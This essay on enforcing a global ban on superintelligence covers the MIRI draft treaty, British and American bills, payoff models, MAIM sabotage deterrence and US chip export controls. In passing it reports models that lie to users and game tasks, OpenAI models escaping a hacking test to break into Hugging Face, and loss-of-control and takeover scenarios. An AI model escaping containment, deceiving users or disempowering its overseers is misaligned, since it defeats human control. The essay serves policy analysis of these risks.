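# Who Would Enforce a Global Ban on Superintelligence?

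## What would the ban forbid, and who might enforce it?

Artificial superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed example of it yet, though several AI companies openly aim to build one. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and some legislators have called for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, backed by limits on the computing and research that lead to it. Enforcing such a ban would mean detecting breaches, deciding whether one had occurred and compelling the violator to stop. No body has that job today, and the proposals differ a good deal on who should.

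In September 2026 President Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he was apparently unaware that the second term already had a specific meaning. Campaigners for a ban use it in that older, much narrower sense.

### The case for a ban, and who rejects it

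The argument for a ban begins with how AI is made. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point out that an automated training process, rather than hand-written code, shapes a system's behaviour. The process adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, and nobody can read a system's goals off those weights or set them by hand. Current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could disempower humanity, either deliberately, to stop people building rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and people would have no chance to correct the mistake. Campaigners gained a public example in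 July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts. Those models were not superintelligent, so the episode is better evidence about how well companies contain their current systems than about what a superintelligence would do.

Many experts doubt the danger that motivates the ban. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. The MIRI team replies that even 10% is far more than governments tolerate from, say, nuclear power. Others share some of the worry but reject a ban. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing" AI development, which falls well short of a ban.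 The British government does not think a ban is the right approach. Trump, whose administration opposes binding controls, told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence".

### What a ban would restrict in practice

A ban has to take effect before the forbidden system exists. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as its creation, which is far more intrusive. They also argue that no method reliably predicts when a developing model will become dangerous. Their draft therefore prohibits the things needed to build one: large training runs, unmonitored concentrations of AI chips, and some kinds of research.

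The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The draft would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, adds a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. These limits are low compared with existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by one estimate about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by that year. People could keep using such models, but nobody could lawfully train a new one at that scale.

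Chips are easier to monitor than software, which is easy to copy and hard to watch. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised processors that come from very few firms. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Inspectors can therefore start at a handful of factories and track the chips from there. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs at its peak roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 running at half that rate could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

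Chips already sold are a harder problem than new ones. The danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips, so inspectors would have to find the old ones too. Scher and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to work, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Controls on chips would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in roughly two years, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough. Single inventions can cut it faster; the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved a factor of about seven on its own. The draft therefore also restricts research, which its proponents concede is "normally a bad idea". The restrictions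 would cover work on more capable general-purpose systems, more efficient AI chips and training spread over many sites, but not narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The MIRI team thinks these limits could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. It admits that an approach to AI needing far less computing would defeat the scheme.

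### Who has asked for one

The broadest demand is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and the public consents. It names no country or enforcer. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that he signed the statement alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures. The signers were unusually diverse politically. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists both the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

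ControlAI, a campaign group run by Andrea Miotti, wrote the first of two national bills, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". ControlAI's draft text, *UK ASI Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence by its power rather than its intelligence, as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The draft makes "demonstrable progress towards an international agreement" a goal for British diplomacy but claims no power to police anyone abroad.

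The bill has poor prospects. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it, but No 10 refused, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found the government open to narrower national security measures. The Commons scheduled the second reading, normally a bill's first debate, for 13 November 2026. Bills from individual members seldom become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance of progressing without the government's support.

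In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 and 24 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until that department had staff and rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI ceiling. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

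Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, counts systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Critics still think the bill reaches too far, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits it would ban. The objection has some basis, since the bill also bars systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI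 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report on the text, those signs include unauthorised cyberattacks, so the models that broke into Hugging Face would seem to be covered.

The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". HK01 suggests this could mean restrictions on countries that continue development outside an international framework. The provision is much stronger than the British text, but it still doesn't name an enforcer.

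Both versions of the US bill were still in committee in November 2026, when the Democrats won both chambers. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to start again in January 2027. Even if the new Congress passed the bill, the president could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published in December 2026, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 representatives.

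### Why one country's ban would not be enough

Even if the American bill passed, it would not stop anyone from developing superintelligence elsewhere. Miotti makes this point about national laws in Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report on the two bills. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt on the rest of the world, they estimate that the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years.

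These estimates measure how long a follower would take to reach the point where the leaders had stopped, not how far that point is from superintelligence, which the MIRI team admits nobody knows. They rest on 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models by test scores. MIRI's *Summary* does not replace them with 2026 figures and says only that the United States and China lead everyone else "by a substantial margin". The six-month gap may also be smaller than it looks. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models, and a rival that holds a copy of the leading model is not six months behind it. Tighter export controls on chips, which Wiblin expects both parties in Congress to support, would tend to widen the gap.

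The argument still holds if both numbers are off by a factor of two. A ban that binds only the leaders delays progress by roughly the length of their lead, after which others overtake them.

### Five tasks of enforcement

Within one country, a single government can handle all enforcement. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new department would monitor and review advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, while the courts would jail offenders. There is no world government to enforce a global ban, so it helps to divide enforcement into five tasks that different bodies might perform.

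To detect violations, an enforcer would have to find chips, training runs and researchers that someone may want to hide. Scher and colleagues propose combining records from the chip supply chain with intelligence gathering, measurements of electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Judging means deciding whether what the detectors found is a breach. How hard this is depends heavily on the rule. An inspector with access to the machines can check whether a run passed 10²⁴ FLOP. But it is a matter of opinion whether a line of research would "significantly increase" abilities toward superintelligence, and largely a matter of opinion whether a system could render the British authorities ineffective. Rival governments could disagree on both questions even with the same evidence.

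Denying materials means keeping chips and chipmaking machines away from anyone who might break the rules, through export controls before a breach or demands that a violator give up hardware after one.

Punishment covers prison and fines for people and companies, and trade sanctions, frozen assets or visa bans for states. It is meant to deter violations by leaving violators worse off, but it can deter a government only if that government expects to last long enough to suffer the consequences and does not think superintelligence would make it immune to them.

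The MIRI draft lets states take "protective action" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, ranging from trade restrictions and visa bans to, in the extreme case, targeted cyber or military operations. It permits force only in an emergency or after states have exhausted the alternatives, and requires them to end it once the project ceases. How soon force becomes an option depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs from the first visible breach to finish the forbidden system. The draft deliberately accepts a shorter breakout time so that existing AI chips can keep running for their ordinary uses. If the world dismantled the chips and their supply chain instead, Scher and colleagues think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

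### Four candidates

A hostile commentator in RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) asked who would enforce a worldwide ban, since the US Senate has no authority over Papua New Guinea. Supporters of a ban have at least four possible answers.

The United States could enforce the ban alone, as a hegemon strong enough to impose rules on other states. It would use its hold over the chip supply, its financial sanctions, its intelligence agencies and its armed forces. The export-control clause in the Sanders and Casar bill is a modest step in this direction.

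The United States and China could enforce the ban together. Joint rule over a matter by two or more great powers is called a condominium, and the MIRI draft comes close to one because its governing council would at first have only those two members. Other states would join later, through persuasion, benefits or pressure.

A treaty coalition is a group of states bound by a treaty and open to new members, in which no one or two states hold the deciding power. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home, then assemble a coalition to ban it globally. Sobel wants the subject on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Miotti also describes a coalition of "strong countries" that ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it, but would begin with bilateral deals backed by deterrence and Western control of chips. Depending on who led it, this arrangement could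 end up closer to American hegemony.

The United Nations Security Council can already impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and its decisions bind all UN members, which include nearly every state. Five of its fifteen members, the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, can each block a decision alone with a veto. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, has urged the UN to intervene in the development of superintelligence. The MIRI draft lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps a state can take if it finds someone else trying to build it.

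## Does the ban need an enforcer at all?

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He thought people behave decently when it is safe to do so, but rely on their own strength when no power is strong enough to protect them. He said the same of "Cities and Kingdomes", which try to weaken their neighbours because they fear invasion. His remedy was a common power that everyone would fear.

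Hobbes wrote that bees and ants live together peacefully without an enforcer, partly because what is good for each of them is also good for all. Some opponents of a race to superintelligence think states are in much the same position. If a superintelligence would ruin the country that built it along with everyone else, each government has a selfish reason not to build one, and nobody needs to compel it.

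### The argument from self-interest

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. Advocates of the race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it finished, because success could make the rival's deterrent useless. If the builders lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it could defeat theirs as well. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their government. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

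Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and both end up worse off. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and cheats only for fear that the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 if both abstain and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table fits their text only if the column player's score comes first.) With those scores, a state should abstain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. An agreement could therefore hold even if inspections were far from perfect, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement.

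Inspections have often been an obstacle to arms control, because access that proves a state is complying can also help an enemy plan an attack. Katzke and Futerman take this explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They expect the problem to be milder for a ban on superintelligence, since a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that the rest of the economy does not depend on. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing, and algorithms have been moving in that direction.

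Their argument still leaves some role for force. They write that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough", which means a government tempted to build superintelligence would hold back partly because it expected someone to attack it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI rely more on the size of the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no government that understood the threat would reject a ban, because building superintelligence would be suicide. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, in defiance of international law, presumably because its leaders thought the weapons made them safer, and a government could make the same mistake about superintelligence.

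Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this. They accept that a state might build superintelligence if it believed it had a 95% chance of gaining wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but a state could still act on them. So they want monitoring, strict enforcement and, as a last resort, military force. On the need for enforcement, they are closer to Hobbes than to Katzke and Futerman.

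### When would a state build anyway?

A simple calculation helps show which states would abstain on their own. Suppose a government thinks that building superintelligence would end in catastrophe with probability p. A state that succeeds gains 1, and a state that comes second to a successful rival loses 1. In a catastrophe, every state loses 9. If nobody builds superintelligence, every state scores 0.

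The numbers are only illustrative. The calculation assumes that p is the same whoever builds superintelligence, that a state deciding to build it finishes before its rivals, and that governments choose the option with the best average result.

Building is then worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p, which is positive only if p is below 10%. Abstaining while a rival builds is worth −(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = −1 − 8p, because the state that abstained suffers the catastrophe too.

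| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The state builds | +0.5 | −1 |
| It abstains and no rival builds | 0 | 0 |
| It abstains and a rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The government that puts the risk at 5% builds superintelligence whether or not its rivals do, so reassuring it that they won't build isn't enough to stop it. Two such governments would be in a real prisoner's dilemma. If they raced with an even chance of winning, each would have an expected payoff of −0.45. Both would do better if neither built, which gives each a payoff of 0, but neither would gain by stopping alone.

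The government that puts the risk at 20% abstains if it trusts its rivals. If it thinks a rival will build with probability q, abstaining is worth −2.6 × q on average. Building is worth −1, so it becomes the better choice once q is above 1/2.6, or about 38%. This government is therefore in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In a similar example they give, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds, knowing that it might end humanity.

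The 38% threshold depends on the assumptions. If building gave only an even chance of beating a rival that was also building, the threshold would rise to about 56%. If the government trusted its own engineers more and put the rival's risk of catastrophe at 30%, the threshold would fall to about 29%.

The estimated harm from a catastrophe matters even more. A government that put it at 99 instead of 9 would build only if p were below 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares think p is close to 1, which would rule out building at either value. But in the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, and a government that took its estimate from them could easily decide to build.

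An enforcer could still change that government's mind. With no rival building, the 5% government gains 0.5 by going ahead, so it will hold back if the probability of detection times the penalty is more than 0.5. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be greater than 1, which is worse than coming second. If they would catch one in ten, it has to be greater than 5. The penalty also has to be larger if the government suspects that a rival will build. If it sees a 50% chance of that, it gains 1.2 by building rather than abstaining, so with 50% detection the penalty has to exceed 2.4.

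These figures assume that the penalty is imposed even if the project succeeds, but a government may expect superintelligence to protect it. An enforcer could instead shut the project down before it finishes. But a government that saw a 50% chance of shutdown would still expect to gain 0.25 from trying, minus what it spent. Unless the project is expensive or a shutdown is very likely, the enforcer has to add some punishment to deter it.

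So an enforcer has to reassure the cautious governments that nobody else is building, and it has to deter the confident ones. If it fails to deter one confident government, it will soon fail to reassure the cautious ones, because even a government that puts the risk at 50% does slightly better by racing (−4) than by abstaining (−5) once a rival is certain to build. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that modest inspections could hold a treaty together if all its members were cautious, but one capable government that thought the risk was small would be enough to undo it.

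### Enforcement by mutual sabotage

Besides racing or waiting, a government whose rival won't stop can wreck the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose a system of deterrence based on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Like Hobbes, they think agreements fail without the threat of force, but MAIM has no common power to enforce them. Each state watches its rivals, judges for itself whether a project has become intolerable, and attacks it if so.

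One argument is that rival states would deter each other without an enforcer. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one could endanger them all. Rivals know this and spy on each other's projects. If they saw a state making a bid for dominance, they would disable its project before it finished. Since every state expects this, none should try.

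Sabotage would escalate in steps. Espionage would come first, then covert interference such as quietly corrupting a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are not advocating attacks. They expect rivals to threaten each other this way regardless, and propose measures to make the threats less dangerous. States would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

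In the example above, the government that puts the risk at 20% and is certain that its rival will build gets −2.6 by waiting and −1 by racing. Sabotage that always worked would be better than racing as long as carrying it out lowered the government's payoff by less than 1. Sabotage that worked half the time would leave the government at −1.3, which is worse than racing, even if carrying it out did not lower its payoff at all. In that case, sabotage would have to work more than about 62% of the time to be better than racing.

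David Abecassis, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, doubts that sabotage would stop AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) he points out that developers track their training runs closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that physically destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably reached only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In the war games he describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both carry on more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which sabotage halted development, though he admits the sample is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is more favourable to deterrence, likewise predicts that it would slow AI development rather than stop it permanently.

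Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research institute RAND, add that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state. The state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. The enforcer that shuts projects down without punishing anyone has the same problem.

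Replying to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that hardened its project against attack would have to spend heavily, would fall behind in research, and would reveal its intentions, giving other states grounds for a stronger response. They note that other powers could also block its supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They don't believe that a state expecting all this would make the attempt. That may be true of many states, but the government that matters most here is the one that thinks the risk is small and the prize enormous, and it has the strongest reason to go ahead anyway.

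### Red lines, detection and escalation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise the trigger, a missile launch. AI abilities improve gradually, so a state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a foreign government would have to judge, from a distance, abilities that even the developers can't predict.

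Hendrycks suggests one clear line, an "intelligence recursion" in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Abecassis objects that this is the latest possible point to react and that a recursion might move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also say deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold.

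The comparison with cyberattacks is limited. A large power cut is a sudden event that both sides would notice, but a laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month never causes one. Vague red lines may deter an obvious bid for dominance, but they do little to deter a gradual one.

A state also has to be able to tell when a rival has crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), thinks that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. Few in Washington expected DeepSeek-R1, which its developers credited partly to better algorithms rather than more hardware. He says the United States might attack by mistake when China was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or might miss a new design and find that China already had superintelligence. More intensive spying could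 make matters worse, because the methods that reveal a rival's progress can also be used to steal its secrets, and the rival can't easily tell which is happening.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but he considers that unprecedented blackmail.

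The remaining worry is war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American policy on cyberattacks, but Wildeford and Delaney use the same policy to argue the opposite. If the United States might answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, sabotaging an American data centre would be so dangerous for China that its leaders might prefer to risk American domination. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if states made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Arnold describes how mutual fear could escalate until each government concludes that it must attack first because the other is about to.

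Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. Rivals would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if no one had written a theory about it, and a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Miscalculation should be less likely if states know the steps of escalation and talk regularly. Rehman and colleagues call threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against the aggression of a state seeking total dominance, a claim that international lawyers would certainly contest.

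Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger. But that argument supports MAIM only over an unmanaged race. A ban with agreed limits and inspectors would be another alternative, and they expect deterrence to develop into something similar.

Some of the RAND analysts would rather reduce what a state fears from coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI ecosystem resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. In the payoff example, halving the loss from coming second would raise the 20% government's threshold from about 38% to about 45%. The increase is small because that government mostly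 fears that a rival's project will cause a shared catastrophe, and being able to withstand a dominant rival would not prevent one.

Abecassis proposes moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centres. The MIRI draft draws its lines in the same place. An early line is easier to monitor and leaves time for a milder response than a missile strike, but the world would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, which MAIM was meant to preserve.

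Even with an earlier line, someone has to decide when it has been crossed. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself, on evidence its rivals may never see. Most governments lack both the intelligence agencies to watch an American or Chinese project and the means to disable one. They would depend on the great powers to stop each other, and would have no say if those powers agreed to let a project continue.

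## Could the United States enforce the ban alone?

Under hegemony, one government would decide who was violating the ban and force them to stop, and only the United States is strong enough to try. The Trump administration doesn't want to, because it opposes binding controls on AI. If a later president signed a ban at home and tried to impose it on other countries, most of the tools would be ones that Washington already uses for other purposes.

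### Chips and the reach of American law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can require a licence to send particular goods to particular buyers. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it extended the controls to more chips, machines and countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. By late 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

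American law also reaches foreign firms. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or machines. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some of these, so the rule can cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. In May 2025 BIS went further and issued guidance presuming that Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's, are the product of an export violation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) treats the guidance as effectively barring anyone of any nationality from using, selling, financing or servicing the chips.

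For years these controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could still rent time on one in another country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served Chinese firms, above all ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

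BIS moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give a Chinese company access to computing power above a set limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already in place, so a foreign operator must seek US permission before it starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. Suppliers must keep records of who owns the data centre's customers. The Commerce Department also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

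No other government supervises computing in as many countries as the United States does, but the limit is far too high for a ban. It equals about 750 H100 chips, which at half their peak speed would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size the MIRI draft prohibits, in about 15 days. To enforce that draft, BIS would have to cut the limit to 16 chips and apply it to customers of every nationality, including Americans.

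The rule may also be on weak legal ground. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said it lacked authority over computing power sold as a service, and had pressed Congress for a law to cover it. The announcement of the rule credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split inside the government.

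### Allies, banks and sanctions

Washington also needs the countries that supply the chip industry. In December 2025 it founded Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to make technology supply chains less dependent on China. The group now has 26 signatories. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of them signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology (VOA, 2026). Inspectors enforcing a ban would need that kind of cooperation.

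But the declaration's purpose is almost the opposite of a ban. Its text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to growth led by "super intelligence", the American government's new name for AI in general. One of its five proposed working groups would promote adoption. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, are not among the ten signatories.

Members of the group also hedge. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026), a Hong Kong editorial, points out that Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration. Australia and Singapore signed it in San Francisco, and within days Australia had agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing and Singapore's prime minister had promoted cooperation with China. Singapore had some reason to hedge, because the day after it signed, BIS added it and four other countries to those that need licences for advanced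 chips. Three of those four, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, belong to the 37-member World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.

Financial sanctions also give the United States leverage. Banks everywhere settle dollar payments through American banks, so a foreign bank that keeps serving a company on the US Treasury's blacklist risks losing access to dollars. Few commercial data-centre firms could survive for long if banks refused to serve them. Governments can endure sanctions for much longer. Iran, for example, enriched uranium to near weapons grade under some of the heaviest American sanctions.

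### How much gets through

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell China the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on exports at half the number sold to American customers. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

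Beijing had been blocking most of the chips itself. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even 10,000 is enough to matter for a ban, because by the same calculation as before, they could complete a 10²⁴ run in a little over a day.

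China held the chips back because it wants its companies to buy Chinese ones. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* in August that American approval had come too late for NVIDIA because domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Controls on chipmaking machines make such chips slower and more expensive to produce, but they don't help American inspectors count them.

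In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Unless an enforcer can narrow that range, it has little idea how much computing power a hidden project could use.

China has leverage too. The Standard cites data showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, and chipmakers depend on several of them. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). China suspended its newest restrictions on rare earths at about the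 same time.

### The coalition plans of 2024

In 2024, a popular idea in AI strategy was that the United States should lead a group of democracies. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the US government to take over the development of superintelligence, work closely with a few allies, and offer a wider group of countries a share of the benefits. He argued that a comfortable lead over China would give the United States time to make the systems safe, and that once the lead was decisive, Washington could offer its rivals a deal to end the race.

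Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority and an offer to share the benefits of AI to win over the rest of the world, until the last holdouts found it wiser to stop competing.

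Both plans depended on stopping other people, but neither was a ban, because both men wanted the coalition to build very powerful AI first. A government that feared an American bid for supremacy could have cited either essay as evidence.

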